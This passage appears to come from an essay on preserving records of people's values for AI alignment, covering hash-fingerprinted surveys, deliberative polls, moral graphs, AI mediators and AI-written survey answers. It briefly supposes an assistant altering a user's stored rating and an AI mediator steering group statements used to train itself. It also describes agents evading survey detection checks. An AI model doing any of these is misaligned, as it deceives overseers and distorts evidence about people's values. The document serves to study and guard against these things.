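| What to store | Details | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Questions, definitions, answer options and their order, in every language used | Nobody can ask the same question again |
| Raw answers | Each person's answers, including repeats, "don't know" and written reasons | Averages hide noise and opposite changes |
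| Context | Technologies the person already used, and what they saw before answering | Nobody can tell what the person was unexposed to |
| Sampling method | Who received invitations, who refused or dropped out, and any weights | Differences between samples look like changes in values |
| Date | The day of each answer | Nobody can tell which events came first |
| Consent | Permission to store, reuse and follow up | The answers may be unusable |
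| Fingerprint | A code that anyone can recompute from the file | Nobody can rule out later editing |

The Swiss paper does well on several of these. It reports the main questions, the definition, the dates and how many participants were lost. In the first wave, 2,318 people started, 566 dropped out and 238 failed an attention check.

Consent is harder to get right in advance. Anonymous answers protect people but prevent anyone from following individuals, as with the sex-role questions in Notel. A company could instead store names separately and link them to answers by a code, so that it can contact people again. It should also ask specifically about future uses, because someone who agrees to let researchers study her answers hasn't necessarily agreed to let a company train an AI system on them.

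The fingerprint comes from a cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same number, while changing a single rating gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same number. In January, the company would compute the fingerprint and deposit it with several outside bodies, which would publish it with the date. In December, anyone with access to the file could recompute the number and compare. If the assistant had changed Alice's rating from 8 to 3, the numbers wouldn't match. This check is much more reliable than showing Alice her answers, since people often accept altered answers as their own.

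A matching fingerprint shows that the file hasn't changed since the deposit, not that the answers were honest. A company could invent its data before depositing it, or deposit ten versions and later present only the most convenient one. The outside bodies should therefore publish every deposit, and preferably an independent organisation should collect the answers. A fingerprint also can't restore a lost file, so several institutions need to keep copies of the file.

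People may later withdraw their consent, and deleting their answers would change the fingerprint of the whole file. The company can instead compute a separate fingerprint for each person and deposit a fingerprint of the complete list of these. It should add a long random string to each person's answers before computing their fingerprint. Otherwise an outsider who saw the list could try all eleven possible ratings of home cooking and find the one that produced Alice's fingerprint. If she withdraws, the company deletes her answers and random string from every copy but leaves her fingerprint in the list, so anyone can still check everyone else's answers.

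## Deliberation as a record of considered judgement

A fingerprint can show that nobody has edited Alice's answers since January, but not that she thought about them for more than ten seconds. The deliberative poll, one of the best-developed ways to elicit considered judgements, surveys the same people before and after a long, organised discussion.

### How a deliberative poll works

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) sets out the procedure. The organisers draw a random sample of the public and survey it before anyone sees the project's material. Participants then receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, which an advisory committee of people with different views has checked for balance and accuracy. They meet, usually over a long weekend, in randomly assigned small groups. A trained moderator makes sure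 each group covers the competing arguments, without hinting at his or her own opinion. Each group also agrees on questions for panels of experts who disagree with one another. At the end, participants answer the original survey again in private. Where possible, a control group answers both surveys without the briefing or discussions.

Nobody asks the participants to vote or reach agreement, which distinguishes the method from a citizens' jury. Any consensus appears in the private questionnaires.

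People usually have little reason to study a policy closely, because one opinion among millions is unlikely to change anything. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* concludes that even a poll with a good sample will differ considerably from the public's considered judgement. In a group of a dozen, each person's view matters more, and others may ask for reasons. The resulting answers should plausibly also last, because someone who has kept her view after hearing the best objection to it is less likely to abandon it when she hears that objection again.

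But a weekend might instead produce opinions that a different weekend, with other companions and experts, would not. To find out, researchers could survey people, have them deliberate, and a year later have them deliberate again with new organisers and a new briefing. Let S be the average answer in the first survey, and D₁ and D₂ the averages after each deliberation. The first deliberation predicts later considered judgement better than the quick survey does if

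|D₁ − D₂| < |S − D₂|.

### A weekend in Dallas

The best-known American example is "America in One Room", which brought 526 registered voters to a Dallas hotel in September 2019. All but three completed it, and 844 people served as controls. Participants spent the weekend in groups of about 13, discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). These are some of the party averages:

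| Proposal | Republicans before | Republicans after | Democrats before | Democrats after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.05 | 4.72 | 3.30 | 2.39 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 4.24 | 6.15 | 7.16 | 8.56 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 3.26 | 2.57 | 8.31 | 6.34 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 2.68 | 1.35 | 6.82 | 3.51 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.50 | 2.96 | 8.10 | 7.94 |

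The share of Republicans who wanted fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and Democratic support for the newborn bond fell from 62% to 21%. Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarised between the parties. The parties moved closer on 22 of these, though not on the Green New Deal. Members of each party also rated the other 13 or 14 points more warmly on a 100-point scale, while the control group barely changed.

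Among people who had given a polarised proposal a 0 or a 10, average ratings moved towards the middle on all 26 such proposals. This was almost inevitable, because ratings at the ends of the scale can only move inward and extreme ratings tend to regress to the mean, so the control group is essential. The movement remained significant on all 26 proposals when the researchers compared it with the control group's.

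These are large changes in opinions about policy, but not necessarily in values. Democrats who became less supportive of the $15 minimum wage had heard that a single national figure would not reflect differences between local economies, but they may have cared about low-paid workers as much as before.

### Ten months later

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed both groups through the 2020 presidential election. They combined the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' averages were:

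| Issue | Before the weekend | Just after | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |

Most of the change had gone by July, and the rest seemed to disappear when the researchers compared it with changes in the control group. On every issue except health care, the July average was closer to the quick survey taken before the weekend than to the considered answers given at the end of it. The quick survey would therefore usually have been the better predictor of an ordinary survey ten months later.

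This is not quite the test proposed above, because nobody deliberated again in July. The participants had also just lived through months of a bitter campaign. The organisers reply that a deliberative poll is meant to show what the public thinks while the arguments are fresh, and that people drift back as memories fade and they return to their usual friends and media. That is a good reason to keep the record, since a record can outlast the opinion it describes, but it doesn't settle which answer deserves more weight. A Republican who returned to his old view on refugees may have forgotten what he learned in Dallas, or he may have been swayed by the occasion and reconsidered at home. A second discussion in July would have helped to separate these explanations, because the same arguments should have moved him again if he had merely forgotten them.

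A year after the weekend, the researchers asked about voting but did not repeat the policy questions. In October 2020, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% of the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a civic awakening. In October the participants were following the campaign more closely, and in July they had been more confident that their opinions were worth hearing and more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress.

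The raw gap surely exaggerates the effect, because the groups already differed before the weekend. Participants began 0.33 points more liberal than the control group on the policy score, and the share with no education beyond high school was 11 percentage points lower. The researchers built a model from the control group's initial characteristics and votes, and it predicted most participants' votes well. It underestimated support for Biden mainly among those who had started between 3 and 5 on the policy score. They also estimated that the weekend's shift in policy views raised the probability of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points overall, and by 5 or 6 in that middle group. Other effects of the weekend may have added to this, but the estimate is far below the raw gap of 24 points.

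### The people in the room

The initial differences also bear on the objection that participants select themselves. A random invitation doesn't produce a random group if only some people will give up a weekend and travel to Dallas. The organisers note that participants and controls did not differ significantly on five of seven questions about general political knowledge. The two groups were also about equally likely to say that people who disagreed with them had good reasons. This is reassuring about two of the most obvious ways volunteers might be unusual, but they may differ from other people in ways the survey missed.

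The organisers could improve the comparison as the deactivation experiments did, by recruiting only people willing to take part and then drawing lots to decide who does. The results would still provide little evidence about those who refuse, so a record should keep their initial answers if they will give any.

Discussion itself can also change people's views. In a Stanford News report, Larry Diamond, one of the researchers, described conservative professionals talking with homeless people, and attitudes shifting as participants learned how a proposal would affect others in the room. Deliberation is meant to produce some of these shifts. Hearing from a colleague with an undocumented relative, for example, can teach someone what deportation involves. But people may also want to agree with companions they have come to like, and the final rating doesn't distinguish that from the effect of learning.

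Private questionnaires and the absence of a vote reduce the pressure to conform in public, and more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. Participants could still have influenced one another. Removing discussion would not easily solve this, because Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls in which people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

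Influence within groups also reduces the amount of independent evidence, as it did with the five couples earlier. If n people meet in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between the answers of two people in the same group, the sample is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With 523 people in groups of 13, a correlation of 0.05 leaves the equivalent of 327 people, and a correlation of 0.2 leaves 154. Random assignment makes the correlation measurable. If the groups end the weekend further apart than chance would explain, their members' views depended partly on whom they happened to meet.

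### Asking the public about AI

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has since used the method for questions about AI. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a forum with 1,545 participants in four countries and 1,108 controls. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a smaller poll in October 2025 about proposals in a Colorado law on automated decisions in areas such as work, health care and housing. The poll involved 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67.

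Those numbers limit what the poll can detect. The smallest difference that a comparison of final answers could detect is about 0.26 standard deviations in the national sample and 0.52 in Colorado, by the earlier rule of thumb adjusted for groups of unequal size. If the standard deviation is 3 on a scale of 0 to 10, the Colorado comparison could easily miss a shift of a full point. Accounting for each person's first answer would improve precision, but correlation within discussion groups would reduce it.

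A month later, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated online about AI agents, systems that plan and act for their users. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. They also preferred an agent that asks about a user's cultural norms to one that guesses. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

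The conditions people attached to these answers are useful evidence. If a survey had asked only whether an agent should manage someone's money, the answers might have shown only that people were cautious, and a developer could not have told whether they objected to the task or to losing control of it.

However, the forum's partners included Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash, several of which have a commercial interest in agents. This strengthens the objection that organisers choose the briefing, and they also choose the questions. The forum's guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see most value in them, which gives little prominence to the view that companies shouldn't deploy agents at all.

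The organisers' main reply is that outside academics and non-profit organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project, checked the briefing for balance and accuracy. The Collective Intelligence Project was not entirely independent, since its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* announced that it had joined the forum as a partner. A partner can still be a strict reviewer, but a record should mention the connection.

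"America in One Room" provides some evidence against a simple political slant in its briefing. Participants moved left on immigration and right on the economy, and a uniformly left-wing or right-wing briefing would be unlikely to produce both shifts. The briefing could still have leaned left on one subject and right on the other. A more direct test would have two rival teams each write a briefing they consider fair, then assign the briefings at random to different groups. The choice of author would matter less if the groups reached similar conclusions. If they didn't, a company that kept only one set of results would be preserving the influence of the briefing's author along with the participants' judgement.

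### A map of reasons

The moral graph, a method from the Meaning Alignment Institute, records what people think matters in a decision and which considerations they regard as wiser. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tested it with 500 Americans chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation (*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, 2024).

Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask an AI. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked what she should do. The others concerned a boy who wouldn't do his homework and the weapons used by rioters at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asked participants what the AI should consider when answering. If someone replied with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about choices they had made, or about someone they admired and what that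 person would pay attention to.

The chatbot turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to attend to when choosing. Klingefjord and colleagues exclude considerations that matter only as a means to something else. When someone picks a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, being able to have an intimate conversation there counts as a value, but the restaurant being open doesn't. The cards also separate values that share a name. Honesty may mean admitting how weak the evidence is to one person and speaking from the heart when it feels risky to another. Participants could edit a card until they were satisfied, and 97% ended up with one.

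To compare the cards, GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another. A story might describe an adviser who used to list many viewpoints and now helps people put their own understanding into words. Participants read three such stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the graph gained an arrow from the first value to the second, labelled with the kind of situation where it applied.

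The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages by the links between them. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that other arrows point to. So if one participant thinks A is wiser than B, and another thinks D is wiser than A, both judgements count in D's favour, even though nobody compared D with B. The method assumes that judgements of wisdom carry over in this way, which Klingefjord and colleagues say needs more research.

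The trial produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, and half the participants finished within 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value was placed fairly in the graph. The researchers also looked at 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these, "informed autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank results as the researchers added more judgements, but fell slightly in a ranking by direct votes. They take this as a sign that the graph can be used to find expertise without anyone naming the experts beforehand. The evidence is encouraging but limited, since that value came up in only about 13 of the 60 conversations.

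The graph would make a richer preference record than a set of ratings. It could show that Alice wanted her assistant to refuse burgers because she cared about keeping promises to herself, and that others thought it wiser to balance this against enjoying a meal with friends. But the trial had no initial survey or control group, so it can't show whether the interviews uncovered people's values or helped create them. Many participants said they came away with a clearer idea of what mattered to them, but we would expect that in either case.

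The stories are the weakest part. GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so a participant who agreed may have been judging the value or responding to a well-told story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model could bias the method and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by having the model write a story for each direction of a change and showing each version to a random half of the participants. If 80% approve of moving from A to B and 20% approve of moving from B to A, the arrow reflects a judgement about the values, but if 80% approve of both, it reflects the storytelling. The small number of loops in the graph is weak evidence that participants were judging the values, because people might have approved the reverse of many arrows if asked.

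In 2024, the researchers were training a language model on a new, larger graph and did not yet know whether people would prefer to use it. They suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones from users' conversations. This would remove one source of the model's influence, but someone would still have to select the stories.

### When an AI system writes the common ground

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI system as a mediator in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Participants wrote their opinions on a social or political question, and the system drafted a statement meant to express what the group had in common. Participants then criticised the draft, and the system revised it. Across experiments with more than 5,000 people, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer and less biased.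 Participants' views often moved towards a shared position.

This result is promising for a group that has to make a decision, but it is harder to use as evidence about values, because people would also converge if the mediator were steering them. Their ratings of bias don't rule out steering. The Hong Kong volunteers rated the chatbot with a hidden aim about as likeable and convincing as the one that chatted about pets.

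A mediator could steer a group without misrepresenting anyone. Suppose five customers discuss what Alice's assistant should do when she contradicts an old request. Under one draft, the assistant would remind her once and then obey, and under another it would wait a day before obeying. Four of the five would accept either draft. If the mediator shows them only the first, the record will show 80% support for reminders, and if it shows them only the second, 80% support for delay. Both figures are accurate, but the mediator has determined the result by choosing which draft to show.

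The problem is worse if developers use the statement to train the system that helped draft it. If the system could predict which draft would be easier to satisfy, it would have a reason to prefer that draft. Using a different company's model to draft the statement would remove the most direct incentive, but models trained on similar data may favour similar compromises.

Some uses of AI in deliberation give it less control than this. The November 2025 forum took place on an AI-assisted platform, and in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues study automated deliberation as a way to reach far more people than an in-person event can hold. Software that allocates speaking time has less influence over a conclusion than software that writes it, although deciding when to move a group on to the next argument can also affect the outcome.

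Researchers could measure a mediator's influence by randomly assigning groups to a human mediator, one of several AI mediators, or no mediator, and surveying everyone privately before and after. If groups with one AI mediator consistently ended up closer to a particular position than groups with another, the difference would come from the mediators rather than the participants' values. The company should also keep the opinions people wrote before the mediator's first draft. They are less considered than the final statement, but the mediator had no part in writing them.

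## How contamination weakens holdouts and records

The opinions people write before an AI mediator's first draft are free of that mediator's influence, but other AI systems may already have shaped them. Holdouts and preference records have the same problem. A woman in the holdout for Alice's assistant may use it to order dinner through her husband's account. Even if she never uses it, she may eat with friends who use it every day. When the company sends her a survey, she may paste the questions into a chatbot. The company may also redesign the plain menu that the holdout uses, so that by December it is no longer comparing the assistant with the original menu.

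A sealed record is safer in one respect, because later events can't change the answers in it. But those answers may already be contaminated when the company seals the record.

### How much contamination a sample can bear

The earlier example of ten answers assumed that the AI system had influenced nobody in the sample. There, uninfluenced people stated the population's true value, A or B, 80% of the time, and influenced people said A 90% of the time regardless. Now suppose that the system has influenced a share c of the holdout. If B is true, the share of the holdout answering B is

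0.8(1 − c) + 0.1c = 0.8 − 0.7c.

If A is true, the share is

0.2(1 − c) + 0.1c = 0.2 − 0.1c.

A learner that ignores contamination treats every answer as 4 to 1 evidence for the value it names, so it favours whichever answer is more common. When B is true, A becomes the more common answer once the share of B answers, 0.8 − 0.7c, falls below one half, at c above about 0.43. Collecting more data then makes the learner more confident in its mistake. If c is one half, a typical sample of 20 has 9 answers of B and 11 of A, giving odds of 4^2, or 16 to 1, for A. A typical sample of 100 gives odds of 4^10, or about a million to 1, for A.

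An analyst who knows c can draw the right conclusion from the same answers. With half the holdout influenced, we would expect 45% of people to answer B if B is true, and only 15% if A is true. An answer of B is 3 times as likely if B is true as if A is true, while an answer of A is only about 1.5 times as likely if A is true as if B is true. Together, the 20 answers give odds of about 160 to 1 for B.

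Contamination still weakens the evidence. The gap between the two expected shares is 0.6(1 − c), so by the earlier rule of thumb, the required sample size grows roughly as 1/(1 − c)².

| Share of holdout influenced | Answer B if B is true | Answer B if A is true | Learner that ignores contamination, when B is true | Sample needed if c is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | Favours B | 1 |
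| 0.2 | 66% | 18% | Favours B | 1.6 times as large |
| 0.4 | 52% | 16% | Barely favours B | 2.8 times as large |
| 0.5 | 45% | 15% | Favours A | 4 times as large |
| 0.8 | 24% | 12% | Favours A | 25 times as large |

Even without knowing c, an analyst may rule out one of the hypotheses. If A is true, no amount of contamination can raise the expected share answering B above 20%, so a large sample in which 30% answer B shows that B is true. But the analyst must know that the system pushes people towards A, and how often uninfluenced people misstate their values. With a real assistant, the company has often set up the holdout to find out which way the assistant pushes people.

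### Members who use the technology anyway

Some members of a holdout will get hold of the technology, and some people who are offered it will never use it. It would be a mistake to deal with this by comparing users with non-users, because people who go out of their way to get the assistant may have cared less about cooking to begin with. The standard correction instead keeps everyone in the group to which the company assigned them. It then divides the difference between the groups' answers by the difference in their use:

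effect of use = (average in assistant group − average in holdout) / (share using it in assistant group − share using it in holdout).

In the home-cooking example, users of the assistant gave an average rating of 3 and people without it gave 6. Suppose that everyone in the assistant group uses it, and that a quarter of the holdout also uses it and comes to give a rating of 3. The holdout's average is then

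0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 3 = 5.25.

The difference between the groups is 3 − 5.25 = −2.25. Dividing by 1 − 0.25 gives −3, which is the true effect. The correction also enlarges the margin of error by a third, so by the 1/(1 − c)² rule the company needs about 1.8 times as many people for the same precision.

The correction assumes that group assignment affects people's answers only by changing whether they use the assistant, and that nobody avoids the assistant because the company offered it. It also requires an accurate measure of use. If 25% of the holdout uses the assistant but only 10% of the holdout admits it, the company will divide by 0.9 and get −2.5. Even the two-week ChatGPT experiment could have missed some use on phones.

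The result applies only to people whose use of the assistant depended on which group they were in. It doesn't cover people who would have found a way to use the assistant anyway, and the assistant may change those people most.

Influence that reaches people who don't use the assistant is a different problem, and the correction doesn't remove it. Suppose that half the people each holdout member knows use the assistant, and that eating with them has lowered non-users' ratings from 6 to 5. With a quarter of the holdout still using it, the holdout's average is

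0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 3 = 4.5.

The difference between the groups is now −1.5, and dividing by 0.75 gives −2. That is a correct estimate of what using the assistant does to someone whose friends already use it. But the company wanted to know what people would value if the assistant didn't exist, and the rating of 6 no longer appears in its data.

### Influence through other people

There is some evidence that AI has changed how people talk. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Yakura and colleagues showing that spoken language has shifted since the release of ChatGPT. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) summarises the finding as people becoming more likely to use words that language models favour, such as "delve". Someone who says "delve" may have picked it up from a chatbot or from a colleague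 who uses one, and a population-wide shift doesn't show which. To establish spillover to non-users, researchers would have to find the same shift among people who had never used a language model.

People can also change their vocabulary without changing their values. There is little direct evidence that AI alters the views of people who don't use it, though there are plausible ways it could happen. Rilla and colleagues suggest that expecting AI to be present may itself change behaviour. Someone playing a trust game might cooperate less if she suspects that her partner is a machine, even when the partner is human. They also expect people to find AI use acceptable in more situations as it becomes more normal. Both effects could influence holdout members who have never used a chatbot.

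Small holdouts are especially prone to spillover. Twitter's control group was 1% of accounts, so nearly everyone its members followed had the ranked timeline. Randomising whole towns or social clusters reduces the problem. The company would offer the assistant to everyone in some towns and no one in others, so most of the people a holdout member knows would also be without it.

Suppose a non-user's rating of home cooking falls by 2 points times the share of her contacts who use the assistant. Suppose also that, in the town design, a fifth of her contacts live elsewhere and half of those contacts use it.

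| Design | Share of her contacts who use it | Her rating |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant anywhere | 0% | 6.0 |
| Whole towns assigned at random | 10% | 5.8 |
| Half of all individuals assigned at random | 50% | 5.0 |
| Only 1% of individuals held out | 99% | 4.0 |

This greatly reduces precision, because people in the same town resemble one another. By the formula used earlier for discussion groups, if the correlation within towns is 0.02, surveying 500 people in each of 40 towns gives only as much precision as about 1,800 independent answers. Surveying ten times as many people in each town would raise this to just under 2,000, the limit for 40 towns at that correlation, so adding towns helps much more than adding people in each town.

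The company could also measure the spillover by varying the share of people in each town who get the assistant. If non-users averaged 6 in towns where nobody had it, 5.5 where a quarter of people had it and 5 where half did, the decline would show how much the assistant influenced non-users through other people. An ordinary holdout gives the company only one of these averages, so it can't tell how far the average has fallen.

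Towns are a poor boundary for influence that travels online. A platform can instead cluster users who interact often, but some friendships will always cross between clusters. National newspapers, supermarket chains and television cookery programmes also reach every cluster. If they adapt to a country full of assistant users, they will affect people in every town, and the effect won't show up in a comparison between towns. An earlier preference record can at least show that ratings have fallen everywhere, though not why.

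### Answers that an AI system wrote

Many researchers recruit participants through websites such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pay people for each survey they complete. Someone who wants to finish quickly can give the questions to a chatbot or have an AI agent fill in the whole form. So even a holdout whose members have never used Alice's assistant could return answers written by another AI system.

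Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, reported "evidently LLM-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions". But the figure was the share of participants in a pilot study on Prolific who copied or pasted anything on a page with an open-ended question. Some of the answers were clearly machine-written, including one that said its author didn't experience confusion as humans do. Other participants may have copied and pasted for innocent reasons, and the version published in 2026 describes these only as potential cases.

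In the main study, the team blocked pasting and added several checks, each of which flagged 0.2% to 4.7% of participants. A few people who passed every check still gave identical nonsensical answers.

In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin tested several ways to detect and prevent AI use in a survey of 250 Americans about drones and privacy. They suspected AI use if someone copied a passage from the survey and pasted in outside text, pasted text for every open-ended question, or admitted using AI. By these criteria, 8% of participants in the standard survey on Prolific were suspected of using AI, compared with 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

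The suspected AI users were more comfortable than the other participants with drones recording them in private spaces such as bedrooms, and less supportive of strict rules for handling the data. In their written answers, the other participants asked for their data to be deleted nearly three times as often. An archive containing all these answers would understate how much people care about privacy.

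AI may not have chosen those multiple-choice answers. The three chatbots that Xu and Malkin tested all passed a simple comprehension question, but only 67.4% of the suspected AI users did, compared with 90.9% of the others. Some people may have used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest at random, though random answers do similar damage to evidence about values.

Trying to prevent AI use didn't reliably improve the answers. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI and found no suspected cases, but the standard survey had only four, so the difference could be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting but estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI. They also found that 29.4% gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question or "traffic jam" to one about data policies.

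### How common are AI-written answers?

The political scientist Sean Westwood has made the strongest case for alarm. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), he argued that an AI agent can now pass as a human respondent and evade the usual quality checks, but acknowledged that nobody had precisely measured how often this happens. In 2026, he and Samuel Frederick published an audit of one platform that used typing speed and pasting as evidence, and argued that the contamination was substantial.

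In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that this work conflates three cases: a person who uses AI to help with an answer, an agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link, and an agent that operates within a survey platform without human involvement. They say Westwood demonstrated only the second. To do the third at scale, an agent would have to build a credible account history and avoid the platform's checks for suspicious patterns over many surveys. The critics also complain that Westwood withheld his code, and that the later audit didn't provide its questions or explain how it chose its sample.

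The journal that had published Westwood's work rejected this reply in May 2026. Andrew Gordon, who co-wrote the reply, works for Prolific, and another co-author used to advise the company. Gordon also led a Prolific-funded study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Prolific's detection tool had correctly classified all 125 AI-completed surveys and all 124 human ones in a test. Gordon thinks the flagged responses came mostly from old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots, because their quality was poor and chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure. Westwood points to Prolific's financial interest and says nobody can verify the result while the company keeps its tool private.

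An independent team has since tested seven platforms and released its data and materials. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first tried 12 detection tests on several AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Some of the tests were useless because many humans failed them. The researchers kept the five that worked best, including measures of typing and hidden instructions that only a machine would read, and counted anyone who failed at least one as a possible AI agent.

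| Study | What counted as suspected AI use | Mechanical Turk | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Pattern of copying and pasting, or an admission | 83.7% | 8% on Prolific |
| Gordon's study, reported by Retraction Watch | Flagged by Prolific's private tool | About 16% | Under 1% across 12 companies |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failed at least one of five tests | 41.0% | 6.0% on Prolific to 19.6% on Qualtrics |

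Since 2.4% of the people tested in person also failed, the rates in the last row include some false alarms. If the tests caught every agent, the share of agents on Prolific would be

(0.060 − 0.024) / (1 − 0.024) = 3.7%,

and the share on Mechanical Turk would be 39.5%. Some of these may be humans who looked up answers or pasted text. The tests may also miss people who type their own answers after getting help from a chatbot.

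Westwood and his critics are partly answering different questions, since an agent could be capable of faking a survey even if few people use one. On the current evidence, the critics seem right that agents are uncommon on the better platforms, while Westwood's alarm seems warranted for Mechanical Turk. Partial help from AI is more common than full delegation. In a survey described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, about a third of roughly 800 Prolific participants said they had used AI to help with open-ended answers.

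Careless and dishonest people remain a problem with or without AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how Litman, who studies online samples, invited respondents to video interviews when their answers looked automated. He found real people and evidence of a global industry that fills out surveys for money. Surveys open to anyone are riskier still. A foot-care survey described in *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* had 32 responses after three weeks, then jumped to 2,334 in the fourth, most of which the researchers suspected were AI-generated.

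### Cheap agents and lost minorities

Cost has been one reason to expect few AI agents in surveys. Zhang and colleagues gave an expert full knowledge of their tests, and the expert built an agent that evaded detection on every test it attempted. But the agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a human, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

This protection may not last. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI agents 40 times each on a survey about attitudes to AI. Three combined free software with language models that anyone can download and run on a powerful home computer, so each survey cost only electricity. These three passed most of the checks and sometimes did better than the commercial agents. No single check caught all nine agents. One hidden instruction caught all three open agents on every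 run, but the commercial agents avoided it and failed other checks.

Written answers distinguished the agents from 3,242 human participants much better than timing or ratings did. This is a problem for preference records, which often consist mainly of ratings. Adding an open-ended question would help, but the study compared average answers, and some of an agent's answers could still pass as human. The participants came from Prolific, so a few of their answers may also have been AI-written. On the other hand, the researchers didn't tune the agents to evade the checks, and somebody with money at stake might.

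Removing suspicious answers can introduce a new bias. Zhang and colleagues asked participants to rate how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people surveyed in person. After the researchers removed the flagged responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. The removal may have corrected the result, but people who use AI to fill in surveys presumably find it more acceptable than others do, so excluding them removes a real minority from the record along with the false answers.

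An archive should therefore keep flagged answers, with a label and the reason for the suspicion. Most researchers don't appear to do this. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from online workers. Of the 44 who had noticed AI-written answers, 56.8% excluded them, 27.3% kept them with a label and 13.6% included them without special treatment. Nine of the 155 reported using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

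The company could estimate how much contamination remains by interviewing a few hundred randomly chosen holdout members in person. If their answers matched those of the members surveyed online, AI-written answers probably would not have distorted the results much. If they differed, the interviews would give a better estimate, although people may also be less frank with an interviewer in the room.

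### When the comparison changes during the study

A holdout can also lose its meaning even if its members don't change. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises a well-known example from the 2020 American election. Academic researchers working with Meta recruited Facebook and Instagram users and randomly gave some of them a chronological feed for about three months. The control group kept the usual feed, which an algorithm ordered.

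People with the chronological feed used Facebook and Instagram much less and spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, the share of posts they saw from untrustworthy sources was more than two-thirds higher than in the control group, while uncivil content fell by almost half. But polarisation, political knowledge and turnout did not differ significantly between the groups.

Spillover may have contributed to these null results. People with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends with algorithmic feeds, and the algorithm could affect what those friends shared. People also moved to other apps with their own algorithms, as in the deactivation experiments.

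The control condition was unusual as well. Meta took emergency measures around the election to limit misinformation, and critics later argued that these had altered the algorithmic feed during the experiment. If so, the control group wasn't using Facebook's ordinary feed. The comparison most people care about is then

ordinary feed − chronological feed = (ordinary feed − emergency feed) + (emergency feed − chronological feed).

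The experiment measures only the last bracket. Suppose, with invented numbers, that untrustworthy sources account for 6% of posts in the ordinary feed, 3% in the emergency feed and 5% in the chronological feed. The experiment would find two-thirds more of this material in the chronological feed than in the emergency feed, even though the chronological feed has a sixth less than the ordinary feed.

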